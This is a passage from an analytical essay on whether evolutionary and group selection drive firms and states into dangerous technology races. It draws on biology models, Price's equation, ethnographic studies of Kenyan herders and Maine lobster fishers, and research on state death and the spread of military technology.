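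Hin and de Roos modelled a predator whose young compete for food with a smaller species that the adults eat. By eating these competitors, the adults leave more food for their young. But a body suited to the food of one life stage is less suited to the food of the other, and selection favours increasing specialisation in one. Past a threshold, the community flips to a state in which the competitors keep food so scarce that young predators cannot grow up. The predators die out and cannot return, because one of their life stages is now too badly adapted. In the model, cannibalism can prevent this.

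*A multi-scale eco-evolutionary model of cooperation* (Abs, Leman and Ferrière, 2020) models soil microbes in a situation closer to a technology race. The microbes release enzymes that break down organic matter into food for any cell nearby. A mutant that puts less into enzymes and more into growth outcompetes its neighbours while feeding partly on what their enzymes release. In a single well-mixed patch of about ten cells, enzyme production fell until the population could no longer feed itself, and it died out in most of ten simulated runs. Producers could persist when Abs and colleagues spread the microbes over many patches, with limited movement of food between them and occasional local extinctions, which is a form of selection among groups.

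Even in models, selection does not usually drive a population extinct. *Evolution of Site-Selection Stabilizes Population Dynamics* (Parvinen and Brännström, 2016) models animals that search for breeding sites and can reject occupied ones. Selection for choosy individuals generally made the population size steadier and spread the animals more evenly, and it led to extinction only occasionally.

The bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* survives starvation by cooperating. Its cells gather into a mound, where some become hardy spores while many others die. Certain mutants form few spores by themselves but more than their share when mixed with ordinary cells. In a well-known 2003 experiment, Francesca Fiegna and Gregory Velicer put mixtures of these "cheaters" and ordinary cells through repeated rounds of starvation and regrowth. Some cheaters persisted in large numbers with little effect on the total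 population, and some persisted after badly disrupting it. Others died out and left the ordinary cells alive. In some mixtures, all the cells died. This shows that cheaters can destroy the population they live in, though much of the outcome depended on which mutant was used, and the experimenters had mixed the strains themselves.

Evidence from nature is much thinner. *Approaches to Macroevolution* (Jablonski 2017), a review of evolution above the level of species, refers only to "potential examples" of evolutionary suicide. It also discusses traits that selection may favour in individuals even though they are linked to a higher risk of extinction for the species, including large bodies in mammals, self-fertilisation in plants and asexual reproduction in animals. A higher risk of extinction is a weaker claim than suicide, because the direct cause of extinction may be a change in climate or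 a new competitor. Evidence of suicide is also hard to collect, because a population that destroyed itself is no longer there to study, and fossils seldom show whether a species' own adaptations caused its extinction. Biology therefore supports the claim that selection can ruin a population, but it provides no estimate of how often this happens.

### How well does the analogy hold?

The ten actors can be ruined without crossing a threshold of the kind that the biological models require. Each new racer adds a little to the danger, and a single unlucky year is enough to cause ruin. In that respect, ruin is easier to reach in a technology race than in an ecosystem, though in most other respects it is probably harder.

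Unlike microbes, firms and states can sometimes see a collapse coming. How much this protects them depends on how well they estimate the risk. An actor gains 1 unit by racing and would lose 150 in the catastrophe, so one who thinks the added risk is below 1 in 150, or about 0.67 per cent, will race out of self-interest. The true figure is 1 per cent, and honest experts could easily disagree by more than the gap between those two figures about an event that has never happened. The most optimistic actors would race first, and their success would look like evidence that they had been right.

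Harm is also rarely shared equally. The developer's own staff and buildings may be closest to the accident, and the public may blame the leading firm rather than the others. Suppose the catastrophe takes 170 units from each racer and 150 from each abstainer. With one racer, the yearly risk is 1 per cent, so the extra loss of 20 units reduces the racer's average lead only from 1 to 0.8. With five racers, the risk is 4.9 per cent and the lead has almost vanished. With six, racers do worse than abstainers on average. A modest difference in who suffers could therefore stop racing from spreading beyond about half the group, although the 4.9 per cent yearly risk would remain. This would work only if actors took the average loss into account before a catastrophe happened.

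The harm can instead fall hardest on those who abstain. A state that builds a new weapon may also be the first to build a defence against it, which makes racing more attractive. If most of the harm falls on people outside the group, the racers may not be harming themselves at all, and ordinary self-interest is enough to explain what they do.

Much also depends on whether the population can survive the first disaster. A smaller accident can reveal a danger that years of success had hidden, and people who have seen one may change the rules. Actors who looked only at relative standing would learn nothing from it, because the racers would still be 1 unit ahead.

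## Can selection among groups correct the harm?

Selection among patches could save the soil microbes in Abs and colleagues' model from ruin. Firms, villages and states resemble these patches, so cultural group selection might spread restraint among countries even if racers got ahead within each country. For that to happen, restrained countries would have to outlast or outgrow the others, or attract imitators.

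### Selection at two levels

Suppose two regions have 100 firms each, and some firms, the careful ones, take a costly precaution that protects their whole region's reputation. A firm's success is the number of firms that follow its practice a year later. It equals 1 plus half the share of careful firms in the region, minus 0.1 for the precaution if the firm is careful.

| | Region A | Region B | Both regions |
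|---|---|---|---|
| Careful firms at the start | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Success of a careful firm | 1.3 | 1.0 | |
| Success of a careless firm | 1.4 | 1.1 | |
| Careful firms a year later | 104 of 132 (78.8%) | 20 of 108 (18.5%) | 124 of 240 (51.7%) |

Careful firms become a smaller share of the firms in each region, because their careless neighbours have the same reputation and lower costs. But the overall share of careful firms rises, because most of them are in region A, which grows by 32 per cent while region B grows by 8 per cent.

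An equation that the geneticist George Price devised around 1970 separates the two effects. Let *P* be the share of careful firms in a region and *W* the region's average success, and let *p* and *w̄* be the same quantities for all firms together. For regions of equal size,

*w̄* Δ*p* = Cov(*W*, *P*) + E(*W* Δ*P*).

The covariance measures selection between regions, and is positive if regions with more careful firms do better. The second term is the average change inside the regions, weighted by their success. Here the terms are 0.036 and −0.016, which add up to 0.020. Dividing by the average success of 1.2 gives the rise of 1.7 percentage points. If the regions had started with 60 and 40 careful firms, the terms would have been 0.004 and −0.024, and the careful share would have fallen to 48.3 per cent.

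So the outcome depends on how different the groups are. Let *F* be the fraction of all variation that lies between groups, which is 0.36 in the first case and 0.04 in the second. Let *G* be the rise in a region's average success when it goes from no careful firms to all careful firms, and *L* be how far a careful firm lags behind a careless neighbour. Rearranging Price's equation shows that care spreads if *G*/*L* exceeds (1 − *F*)/*F*. In this example *G* is 0.4 and *L* is 0.1, so *F* must exceed 0.2.

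Even in the first case, the gain would not last. The careful share falls every year in both regions, so care would eventually disappear unless something kept restoring the difference between the regions or stopped careless firms from outcompeting careful ones within each region.

### What keeps groups different

Large neighbouring groups seldom differ much genetically, because people move and marry between them. Their customs can still stay different if newcomers adopt local ways. The review *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change* notes that migration breaks these differences down when newcomers don't adapt. Conformity, the tendency to copy what most people nearby do, helps preserve cultural differences.

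Punishment can do more, because it can sustain a custom within a tribe without competition between tribes. Among the Turkana, herders in northern Kenya, warriors beat and fine age mates for cowardice on cattle raids, according to Handley and Mathew (2020), in *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*. If the penalty is heavy enough, a coward does worse than a brave comrade, and bravery can survive. Competition between tribes then only has to select among customs that are each stable within their own tribe. *Transmission coupling mechanisms* argues that this kind of group selection escapes the usual criticisms.

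However, punishment can stabilise almost any custom. Smith (2020), in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, quotes Boyd and Richerson's remark about such a custom, X: "It is irrelevant whether X benefits the group or is socially destructive". A laboratory could ostracise staff who ask for more testing as easily as staff who skip it.

The biologists Laurent Lehmann and Marcus Feldman and several colleagues disputed the whole account in 2007 and 2008. In some of their models, altruistic helping evolved less easily through culture than through genes, and conformity did not make it easier. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich replied in *Rapid cultural adaptation can facilitate the evolution of large-scale cooperation* (2011) that these results came from the models' assumptions. In some of the models, customs spread between groups much faster than people adopted successful local practices,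 and in another the entire population mixed in every generation, so groups could not stay different in either case.

Boyd and colleagues illustrated the point with a simulation of 500 groups of 100 people. Half the groups began with one custom and half with another, and each custom gave a higher payoff where it was common. Learners compared themselves with someone from another group 2 per cent of the time, and otherwise with someone from their own. The fraction of variation that lay between groups fell from 1 to about 0.2 when learners responded weakly to differences in payoff, but settled at about 0.8 when they responded strongly.

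The disagreement is therefore mostly about facts, namely how fast people adopt what works locally and how often customs cross between groups. The advantage of conforming is also in some doubt, since *Why humans might help strangers* cites models in which non-conformists do better than conformists. Rival developers of a technology hire one another's engineers and read one another's papers, so differences between them may not last long enough for selection to act on.

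### Evidence from New Guinea, Kenya and Maine

Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson estimated in 1995 that group selection through conflict would take 500 to 1,000 years to spread a useful custom to most groups. They based this on the rates at which groups in New Guinea had broken up or been absorbed. Smith considers this process too slow to explain many patterns of cooperation, which can change within a single generation. Customs can spread faster when groups copy successful neighbours, or when people move to them, but eliminating groups would be far too slow on its own to control a technology that is a few decades old.

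Handley and Mathew tested a different prediction. If competition among groups has shaped the rules of cooperation, people should be more willing to help those who share their customs. They questioned 759 people from four herding peoples of northern Kenya, the Turkana, Samburu, Rendille and Borana, who compete for pasture, water and livestock. The researchers recorded views on 49 customs and used 16 short stories to find out when people thought one stranger should help another or refrain from harming them.

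Between clans or territorial sections of the same people, *F* for customs ranged from 0.002 to 0.058. Between peoples, it ranged from 0.087 to 0.215. By the rule above, a custom that disadvantages those who follow it could spread through competition between peoples if *G* were roughly 4 to 10 times *L*. For it to spread through competition between clans or sections, *G* would have to be at least 16 times *L*. For comparison, the largest genetic *F* in a recent study of 27 neighbouring ethnic groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo was 0.002.

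As predicted, people were less willing to endorse cooperation with groups whose customs differed more from their own. A rise in *F* from 0.05 to 0.15 nearly halved the predicted chance that someone would endorse cooperation. Customs about raiding had the strongest effect, which fits the idea that success in conflict shaped them.

But this evidence comes from one point in time, and peoples who already cooperate may come to share customs. Cultural difference also correlated with geographic distance at 0.93, so their effects are hard to separate, even though distance had no significant effect of its own in the analysis. The Rendille were an exception, as they were readier to cooperate with the Samburu than with other Rendille clans, despite sharing more customs with those clans. Handley and Mathew note that the Rendille are few and militarily weak and depend on the Samburu's friendship, and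 suggest that elders may have worked out this rule by deliberation.

Waring and Acheson (2017), in *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine*, traced the customs of Maine's lobster fishers over a century. The fishers belong to "harbor gangs", usually of 8 to 50 boats, which defend unofficial territories by warning intruders and then destroying their traps. Adult lobsters range over only about 32 kilometres a year, so a gang that conserves them keeps much of the benefit. Four island gangs set their own trap limits in the 1970s, while the state legislature repeatedly failed to agree on one. A 1995 law then created seven zones with elected councils, and within three years every zone had voted for a trap limit.

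Some conservation measures needed no group selection. Fishers adopted traps with escape holes for small lobsters because the holes saved them from throwing the lobsters back. Trap limits are better candidates for group selection, since each fisher could gain by setting more traps than the others. Even so, Waring and Acheson found no direct evidence that gangs had copied one another's territorial tactics, and they acknowledge that gangs seldom disappear. The clearest sign of imitation comes from Isle au Haut, where fishers saw how two other islands had benefited from legal conservation zones and asked, unsuccessfully, for one of their own. Much of the rest may have happened because people understood their problem and negotiated a solution.

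### A model of AI use

Group selection can correct a harm in a recent model of generative AI use in creative work. Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, distinguish between using AI as a complement, where people take suggestions but do most of the work themselves, and as a substitute, where AI produces most of the result. In the model, everyone learns a skill from the most skilled person available. AI reduces the average learning error but also makes people's results more alike, and substitution has the larger effect on both. People then tend to copy the AI habits of those more skilled than themselves.

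The conflict arises because people compare themselves with other individuals, while a group's progress depends on its best performer. In one comparison, complementary use cut the learning error by 20 per cent and the spread of results by 5 per cent, while substitution cut both by half. Suppose a group has 100 learners, the most common result without AI is 4 units below the teacher, and the model's measure of spread is 1. Substitute users then average 1.7 units below the teacher and complement users 2.7 below, so substitution looks better and spreads. But the best of the 100 surpasses the teacher by an average of 1.7 units in a group of complement users, compared with 0.6 in a group of substitute users. The next generation learns from the best, so the complement group progresses faster.

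In a simulated population of 1,000 without groups, substitution took over. When Zhong and colleagues divided the population into three groups and had people copy AI habits mostly from their own group, complementary use eventually spread to all three. But in a broader test, complementary use prevailed only when more than about 90 per cent of this copying took place inside groups.

Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the model lacks strong empirical support. The model also makes correction easier than it would be in a technology race, because the harm stays in the group that causes it. A group that relies too heavily on AI falls behind, and others can see this. If substitution had slowed progress in all three groups equally, the boundaries between them would not have helped.

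### Does group selection explain altruism?

Much of the dispute over group selection is about whether it explains altruism. People can deny that it does and still accept that group selection occurs. Smith writes that it is "almost undeniably true" that some groups have expanded at the expense of others because of their technology or social organisation, as when farmers displaced hunter-gatherers, but doubts that this explains why people cooperate. In experiments, people tend to copy whoever earns most, which often makes them less cooperative, and they punish others mainly when doing so is likely to bring them better treatment later.

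People also design rules for their own benefit. In the 1970s, fishers in the Turkish village of Alanya were depleting their stocks. After a decade of trial and error, they settled on a system of fishing rights that benefited everyone and exposed cheats quickly. They did not need to lose to a rival village or copy one. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* likewise argues that modest punishment may sustain much cooperation by itself. Another difficulty, mentioned in *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, is that cooperative groups gain less from cooperating if most of their neighbours and rivals are also cooperative. This makes costly cooperation harder to evolve, though not impossible.

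Defenders have answered part of this criticism by narrowing their claim. Boyd now argues that group selection favours useful rules that people follow out of self-interest, and does not predict that people will be altruists. Smith in turn accepts that competition can spread rules that somebody designed. Whether restraint with dangerous technology counts as altruism matters little, as long as groups that practise it do better.

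The psychologist Steven Pinker raised a more basic objection in 2012. Natural selection acts on things that copy themselves with random errors, but people invent customs deliberately, and a conquering empire grows without copying itself. Pinker argued that calling this selection adds little to ordinary history. This is a good argument against treating societies as organisms, but a weaker one against the claim that a practice spread because the groups that had it won, which requires neither random errors nor groups that reproduce. The objection does limit what the evidence can prove, since a rule may be useful because people designed it to be.

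### Restraint at home and danger abroad

Even where group selection works, it favours whatever helps a group succeed against other groups, including the ability to harm them. Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd reported in 2011 that about 1 per cent of deaths among Turkana men were caused by violence within the group, and about 50 per cent by raids between ethnic groups. The norms that keep peace within the tribe also help it mount raids with hundreds of men.

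The Maine gangs show the same combination in a milder form. Around 1960, fishers from the upper part of Muscongus Bay began to set traps at its mouth, where fishers from two other harbours worked. After years of sabotage, they turned the mouth of the bay into a mixed fishing area, with heavy losses for the defenders. Waring and Acheson count this as natural selection at the level of groups. Later, somebody sank a boat belonging to fishers from Monhegan Island, who had been among the first to limit traps, in a conflict over the waters around the island.

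Waring and colleagues argue that war selects for aggressive customs and destructive technologies, and they cite the development and spread of nuclear weapons during the Second World War and the Cold War. Price's equation helps explain why the danger to everyone does not prevent this. A loss that falls equally on all groups lowers every group's average success by the same amount, so it leaves the covariance between groups unchanged. A country could do well by stopping its firms from poisoning its own rivers while its government built weapons that endangered every country. Selection among countries would then favour both domestic restraint and international arms races.

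### Only one world

Selection against that kind of racing would require competition at a still wider scale. Waring and colleagues call this the population structure problem. Selection builds complex traits by sorting among many different individuals or groups. Protecting the whole planet would require planet-wide traits, such as worldwide laws and the means to enforce them, and selection could build these only among many societies that each controlled a planet. "The problem is we have only one patch", they write. Meanwhile, selection among smaller groups favours those that extract the most from their shared environment.

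Waring and colleagues compare this with the Gaia hypothesis, which holds that living things and the Earth's physical systems have evolved to regulate the planet together. An animal can regulate its temperature because selection acted on a long line of competing ancestors, but the Earth never belonged to a population of competing Earths. In newer versions of the hypothesis, unstable ecosystems break down and reassemble until a stable one happens to form. Waring and colleagues argue that this process would be much too slow to override selection among human groups. It is also a weak safeguard against dangerous technology, because a disaster may leave nobody to try again.

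They describe two possible futures. On path A, societies voluntarily extend their cooperation until they have institutions that can manage global problems. On path B, societies compete ever more directly for resources. This selects for more competitive societies and may end in ecological collapse or war. They believe selection favours path B, though they admit there is not yet enough evidence to judge how realistic it is. They place any resulting extinction in the very distant future.

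The earlier example of five firms supports the central step in this argument. Each racer gained 1 unit but did 2 units of harm to every firm, including itself. Since all five firms suffered the same total harm, racers finished 1 unit ahead of abstainers. Now suppose there are thousands of such industries, with firms assigned to them at random, and imitators compare firms across all of them. Racers and abstainers suffer equally on average from other firms' racing, but racers also lose 2 units from their own, which is more than the 1 unit they gain. Abstainers therefore finish 1 unit ahead on average, and restraint spreads. If each firm's racing harmed the firms in every industry equally, racers would be ahead again.

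The evidence for the broader theory is weaker. Waring and colleagues show that carbon emissions per person are higher in countries with higher human development, and that among large companies, those with more revenue emit more carbon. They conclude that both kinds of group are probably under selection for higher emissions. But a bigger company would usually emit more even without selection, and neither comparison shows that heavy emitters displaced other groups or attracted imitators. Waring and colleagues themselves call the theory new and untested.

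The argument shows only that selection among worlds cannot produce worldwide restraint, not that such restraint is impossible. Waring and colleagues concede that some global agreements already exist, and that the relevant models leave out foresight, so people may solve shared problems more readily than the models predict. They place their hope in planning and collective action, which they think would have to succeed despite selection.

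The claim that selection among groups works against cooperation between them is too general, because a group with allies can outlast a group without them, as the weaker Rendille seem to have understood. Handley and Mathew describe a hypothetical norm that forbids stealing livestock from anyone who follows the same norm. Its followers do better than people who refrain only from robbing their relatives, so the norm can spread from group to group until everybody follows it, even though there is no other planet to compete with. An agreement to restrain a dangerous technology could spread in the same way if it gave its members something that outsiders lacked, such as access to one another's markets. If the only benefit were a lower risk of catastrophe, outsiders would share it and also keep whatever they gained by racing to develop the technology.

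## Are states selected for dangerous power?

No government rules over states, so races between them are especially hard to correct from above. The American writer Andrew Schmookler built a theory of history on this fact in *The Parable of the Tribes* (1984). He argued that competition between societies spreads whatever makes a society powerful, even if it is bad for the people who live there. Many dangerous technologies confer power, so if he was right, states should be especially prone to acquire them.

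### The parable of the tribes

Schmookler argued against the "commonsense" view of history that people keep inventing new ways to live and choosing the best ones, so life keeps improving. His alternative begins with several societies that live within reach of one another. Each tends to grow, because human numbers rise unless many people die young, and because civilised societies, unlike hunter-gatherer bands, can organise ever more people over ever more land. When two societies meet, each must either stop growing and accept scarcity or take its neighbour's land. No higher authority can keep them apart, so sooner or later one will attack.

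Suppose every tribe wants peace except one, which is strong and ambitious. It may destroy one neighbour and settle the empty land. It may conquer a second and reorganise it to serve the conqueror. A third may flee to some remote and unattractive place, leaving its territory to the aggressor. A fourth may defend itself successfully, but only by copying the weapons or organisation that made the aggressor dangerous. Schmookler called these outcomes destruction, absorption, withdrawal and imitation, and each one spreads the aggressor's ways to more territory.

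Destruction and absorption eliminate a tribe's customs. Withdrawal eliminates them only from the lost territory, since the refugees keep them. Imitation under threat differs from ordinary success-biased imitation because the tribe may hate what it copies and understand exactly why it has to copy it.

Everyone must cooperate to keep the peace, but, as Schmookler put it, "anyone can impose upon all the necessity for power". The argument also depends on attackers gaining at least sometimes, and on defenders having no easier protection than imitating them. A mountain range could provide easier protection, as could a powerful friend, such as the Samburu are to the Rendille. Peaceful tribes could also form an alliance, though Schmookler might fairly reply that an alliance is a way of organising for power.

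Schmookler did not think the theory could predict particular events, which may depend on luck or a leader's wisdom. He claimed only that the overall direction was inevitable once civilisation had begun, and pointed out that civilisations in the Old World and the New developed in similar ways more or less independently. This is fairly weak evidence, since any large farming society has to store food, settle disputes and collect taxes. He also described selection for power as indifferent to human welfare rather than hostile to it. A powerful society needs some order and enough food for its people, so power and welfare often go together. He accepted that antibiotics, fine silk and the idea of liberty could spread because people wanted them.

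He also conceded that the main trends of history could have made societies more powerful even if selection for power didn't cause those trends, because the same changes often served other purposes. These concessions are hard to reconcile with his statement that power spreads "gradually yet inexorably" until it is universal. They reduce his theory to a more modest one, in which selection for power is one strong influence among several.

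Schmookler thought that people had become servants of societies organised for competition, and this was the harm that concerned him most. It falls on each society's own members, unlike a catastrophe that all societies share. To explain collectively dangerous technology, his parable must also assume that a weapon endangers all the tribes about equally, so that the danger does not affect which tribe conquers which.

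### Waltz and Dafoe on competition

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz had put forward a related idea in 1979. According to Milner and Solstad's *Technological Change and the International System*, Waltz held that a world without a ruler puts "evolutionary pressure" on states to keep raising their productivity and military strength. Waltz and Schmookler both expected competitors to become more alike. But Waltz thought that states seek power mainly to be safe, and that they tend to combine against any state that grows too strong. An aggressor therefore meets growing resistance in Waltz's account, while in the parable it may keep expanding. In both accounts, states have a strong reason to copy a weapon that works.

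In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe applied this reasoning to technology in general, under the name "military-economic adaptationism". He wanted to explain how technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own path and reshapes society, could be partly right. Historians who look closely at a single invention usually find that engineers, customers and officials could have made it differently. Dafoe argued that people do have such choices within one society over a few years, but that across many societies and over long periods, military and economic competition removes the choices that sacrifice too much power or wealth.

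This is a sensible compromise, but it makes the theory less useful for judging a new danger. A country might be safe without a weapon for ten years but not for a hundred. If the technology could cause a catastrophe within ten or twenty years, governments' choices in that time may matter more than the long-run tendency.

### Two centuries of technology

Many countries adopt many technologies quickly in some periods and slowly in others. In 2021 Milner and Solstad tested whether competition between states speeds up adoption. New technology usually has domestic opponents, such as the owners of a business it would ruin, who press the government to obstruct it. Milner and Solstad cite an earlier estimate that such lobbies account for half of the observed variation in how technologies spread. They argue that governments overrule these lobbies when they fear that foreign rivals will exploit their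 weakness.

In one mathematical model, a country gets into a dispute with probability *p*, against a rival whose strength could be anywhere between −γ and γ. The gain from a small improvement in technology is proportional to *p*/γ, so it is larger when disputes are likely and possible rivals are close in strength. If rivals' strengths range from −10 to 10, a country that improves by 1 unit overtakes 5 per cent of them. If strengths range only from −2 to 2, the same improvement overtakes 25 per cent. The model therefore predicts that governments will support new technology most when power is spread evenly.

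To measure how evenly it was spread, Milner and Solstad used a standard index of each state's share of the world's population, urban population, soldiers, military spending, iron and steel, and energy use. If π*ᵢ* is the share held by state *i*, and there are *n* states, the concentration of power is

√[(Σπ*ᵢ*² − 1/*n*) / (1 − 1/*n*)].

This measure of concentration is 0 if all states have equal resources and 1 if one state has everything. If one of ten states holds half the resources and the other nine share the rest equally, it is 0.44. The actual value stayed between 0.22 and 0.42 over the two centuries in the study.

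They compared these figures with the use of twenty technologies, including railways, telephones, tractors and electricity, in nearly 160 countries between 1820 and 2008. On average, use per person grew by 4.26 per cent a year, a rate that doubles it in about 16 and a half years. A fall in concentration of one standard deviation, from 0.28 to 0.24, was associated with growth of 5.6 per cent a year, which doubles use in about 12 and a half years. A change in concentration had a larger effect than a comparable change in a country's wars or political system.

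Milner and Solstad then used a Granger test to check which change came first. Past levels of concentration improved predictions of adoption, even after accounting for past adoption, whether the test went back one year or four. Past adoption did not improve predictions of concentration. This makes it less likely that new technology was spreading power more evenly in the short run, but a third factor could still have changed concentration first and adoption later. Milner and Solstad acknowledge that the test cannot establish cause and effect. Although there are 80,000 observations, the evidence is also limited because concentration has only one value a year for the whole world.

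The result concerned mostly benign technologies. Railways and telephones made people better off, so a government that adopted them out of fear of its neighbours also benefited its citizens. The effect grew by about 20 per cent when Milner and Solstad excluded televisions and cash machines, which are of little use in a conflict, as expected if fear of rivals is the cause. Civilian technologies can still have large military effects. In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) use the case of electricity to argue that a general-purpose technology gives an advantage to armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry. This makes it difficult for a government to adopt such a technology for civilian use while staying out of military competition over it.

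Milner and Solstad's list of the obstacles that competition removes includes safety fears and strict safety standards as well as the self-interest of old industries. A government frightened enough to overrule landowners who dislike railways may also overrule people who have good reasons to worry about a new technology. The study measured how fast technologies spread, not how carefully, so it cannot show how often this happened.

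Sweden illustrates how fear of foreign rivals can change policy. By 1853 its parliament had been rejecting state funding for railways for more than 25 years, and private schemes had failed. Large landowners feared that industry would weaken their political position, and some opponents warned that trains would spread cholera. Soon after the Crimean War broke out more than a thousand miles away, parliament approved large public investments in railways, and Johan August Gripenstedt, later the finance minister, compared them to fortifications. By the early 1870s Sweden was spending almost 15 per cent of government revenue on building railways. Their military uses had been common knowledge for years, but the war made defence more urgent. The Swedes debated the change and chose it deliberately rather than blindly copying a winner, and no state had to disappear for it to happen.

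### Weapons before industry

Yearly figures of this kind don't exist for most of history. In *Rise of the war machines*, Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues (2021) used Seshat, a historical database, to follow military technology over almost 10,000 years before the Industrial Revolution. They chose 35 areas around the world, each about 100 kilometres square, and recorded which military technologies the societies there used at each century mark. The sample covered 373 societies, and they combined 46 features into a score for weapons, armour, projectiles, fortifications, metals and animals. They then asked what best predicted an area's score a hundred years later.

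Existing military technology was a strong predictor, and so was world population, perhaps because more people means more inventors. Areas close to the Silk Routes, the trade network across Eurasia, gained technology faster. So did areas that had iron and cavalry, and those whose people spoke a language related to that of a well-armed society. Farm yields had a weaker effect, and some checks did not confirm it. World population, iron and cavalry, the Silk Routes and farm yields together accounted for more than 70 per cent of the variation in scores.

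Turchin and colleagues conclude that a society's weapons depended mainly on the network of trade and rivalry it belonged to. Its population, territory and sophistication of government made no consistent difference. Societies on the Arabian Peninsula, for example, were still fairly small when they adopted much of the military technology used across Eurasia around 300 CE, as their trade with the Persian and Roman empires grew. Mounted archers from the steppe forced the farming societies within their reach to adopt cavalry or improve their walls and armour.

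This looks much like the parable, and it is some of the best evidence that military practices spread from one society to another. But the study followed places rather than societies, so a rise in the score could mean that the local society copied its neighbours or that a better-armed neighbour conquered it. Turchin and colleagues say future work will have to separate the two. They had no direct measure of the intensity of warfare, and places on the Silk Routes received news and goods as well as enemies. Closeness to a well-armed area did not predict a higher score once they had controlled for the other factors, and some areas lost technologies for a time.

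### How often do states disappear?

Selection by elimination requires states to disappear. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal calls this state death, which *The Return of Conquest?* (Fazal, 2022) defines as the formal loss of control over foreign policy to another state. Between 1816 and 1945, one state died every three years on average, and about a quarter of all states died violently at some point. The world then had roughly 65 states, about a third as many as now, so the average risk of state death was about 0.5 per cent a year.

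If each state had a 0.5 per cent chance of disappearing every year, that rate would be high by today's standards but low for an evolutionary process. Suppose one state in ten has a practice that makes it completely safe from conquest, while the others face this risk. It would take about 440 years for half the surviving states to have the practice. Real practices seldom offer complete safety, and few military technologies stay important for four centuries.

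Counting states may understate the effect of conquest, because the winners grow. When Britain took over the states of precolonial India, its institutions spread to far more people than the number of states eliminated suggests. Lists of states also tend to be less complete outside Europe. The Asian Review of Books' review of *Before Colonization*, by Charles Butcher and Ryan Griffiths, mentions Dagestan, which lasted from 1834 to 1859, and Herat, which lasted from 1829 to 1863. States were probably eliminated most often during the period of colonial conquest. Governments also fall much more often than states do, and a defeat can bring down a government and discredit its policies without changing the country's borders.

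However, about half the states that have died violently since 1816 later regained independence. This reverses some of the elimination, but a country may have little reason to restore its old army or institutions after decades of foreign rule.

In *State Death in the International System*, Fazal (2004) compared states that survived with states that died, and found that the link between power and survival was "tenuous". States that lay between two rivals were much more likely to die. Each rival feared that the other would seize the country in the middle, and neither could credibly promise to leave it alone. Poland, which Austria, Prussia and Russia divided among themselves between 1772 and 1795, is the best-known example.

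This is a problem for the parable, which requires powerful states to survive because of their power. A state cannot copy another's location, so selection against badly placed countries does not spread any practice. Diplomatic recognition also seems to have helped states survive. African and Asian states that had only commercial treaties with the imperial powers were more likely to disappear than states in Latin America and the Middle East where those powers kept embassies and consulates. If selection favoured anything there, it may have been good relations with powerful states. Weapons could still have been useful despite Fazal's finding, because power may decide which neighbour absorbs a badly placed country even if it poorly predicts which countries disappear.

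### The decline of conquest after 1945

Violent state death almost ceased after the Second World War, though North Vietnam took over South Vietnam in 1975 and Iraq tried to annex Kuwait in 1990. Fazal also counts the American occupations of Afghanistan and Iraq as violent state deaths, although the United States did not try to take territory from either country. More often, a powerful state has installed a friendly government and left the borders unchanged, as the Soviet Union did in Hungary in 1956.

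Fazal attributes much of the change to a norm against conquest, which the United States helped to write into the United Nations Charter and then enforced. Nuclear weapons, growing trade and fear of another world war also made conquest less attractive. With this protection, states no longer needed military strength to survive. That was not always good for their citizens. Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator of Zaire, could concentrate on enriching himself partly because he did not need a strong army to defend the country's borders.

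*The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025) complicates this account by reporting that the decline in state death among sovereign states after 1945 disappears when the developed world is excluded. In the developing world, state death became less likely only for "territorial contenders", which hold territory without being recognised as sovereign. One possible reason is that many of the African and Asian states that vanished before 1945 were never fully recognised, and so count as contenders. Still, a norm meant to protect sovereign states cannot easily explain a decline that occurred only among contenders.

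The decline in violent state death may not last. Fazal warned in *State Death* that it could become common again if American power or preferences changed. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Fazal (2025), in *Conquests Are Back*, described the norm against conquest as crumbling. Hathaway and Shapiro (2025), in *Might Unmakes Right*, point to President Trump's threats to take territory by force. Most territorial conflicts do not threaten a state's survival, and Fazal treats the attempt to capture all of Ukraine as an outlier. But governments respond to what they think may happen, so a few conquests could make them fear state death again well before it became common.

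### Imitation, fear and prestige

So few states have died since 1945 that most of the spread of military technology in that time must have come from imitation or deliberate choice. Fear can lead states to adopt weapons much faster than conquest could spread them. In 1931 Stalin said the Soviet Union was 50 or 100 years behind the advanced countries and had ten years to catch up, warning, "Either we do it, or we shall go under." A government can reach that conclusion by watching what happens to others, much as Māori tribes in early nineteenth-century New Zealand hurried to acquire muskets once their neighbours had them. A state may also arm when its survival is not threatened, because a weak state may have to give way in disputes that never come to war.

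But the rational arms race already explains much of this, and cultural selection adds to that explanation only when governments copy a successful state without such foresight. For instance, a country might copy the weapons of the last war's winner even though the winner won because of better supplies or its allies. The statistical studies cannot distinguish such copying from a well-founded response to a threat, because both would make technology spread faster when rivals are close.

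### More than one way to survive

If selection for power were strong, it should also leave few kinds of state. In a 1994 book about Europe after feudalism, the political scientist Hendrik Spruyt described three kinds of organisation that competed but coexisted for centuries. These were sovereign states such as France, the city-states of Italy, and the Hanseatic League, an association of northern trading towns. Spruyt argued that war alone could not explain why the sovereign state prevailed. Its rulers could standardise coins and weights, which helped trade, and could make agreements that bound everyone in a fixed territory. They also preferred to deal with other rulers who could do the same. A state could therefore gain by becoming a more reliable partner, as well as by becoming more dangerous in war.

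Different forms of state persisted into modern times. In *From Empire to Nation-State*, Wimmer and Min examine the wars of 1816 to 2001, when empires gradually gave way to nation-states, and argue that this change was a major cause of war. Their argument partly reverses the usual evolutionary account, in which war selects the form of state. Today, large military powers coexist with countries such as Costa Rica, which abolished its army in the late 1940s. Defenders of the parable can reply that small states rely on stronger ones for protection, and that a few armed states are enough to endanger everyone. Both points are fair, but the first implies that a state can survive by means other than its own strength.

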